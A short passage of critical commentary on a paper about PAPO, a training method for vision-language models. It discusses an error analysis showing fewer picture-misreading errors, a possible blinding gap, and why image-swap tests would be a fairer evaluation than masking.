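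The team also hand-sorted 200 errors made by a GRPO-trained 3B model and attributed 67 per cent to misreading the picture. With PAPO, such errors fell by 30.5 per cent. This is useful evidence because the training doesn't target the error categories, although the paper doesn't say whether the sorters knew which model had made each error.

PAPO trains the model to respond differently when part of the picture is missing, so masking or removing the picture would be a poor independent test of it. Image swaps would be more informative because both pictures in a pair are complete, so a model can't do better by becoming erratic when information is missing.
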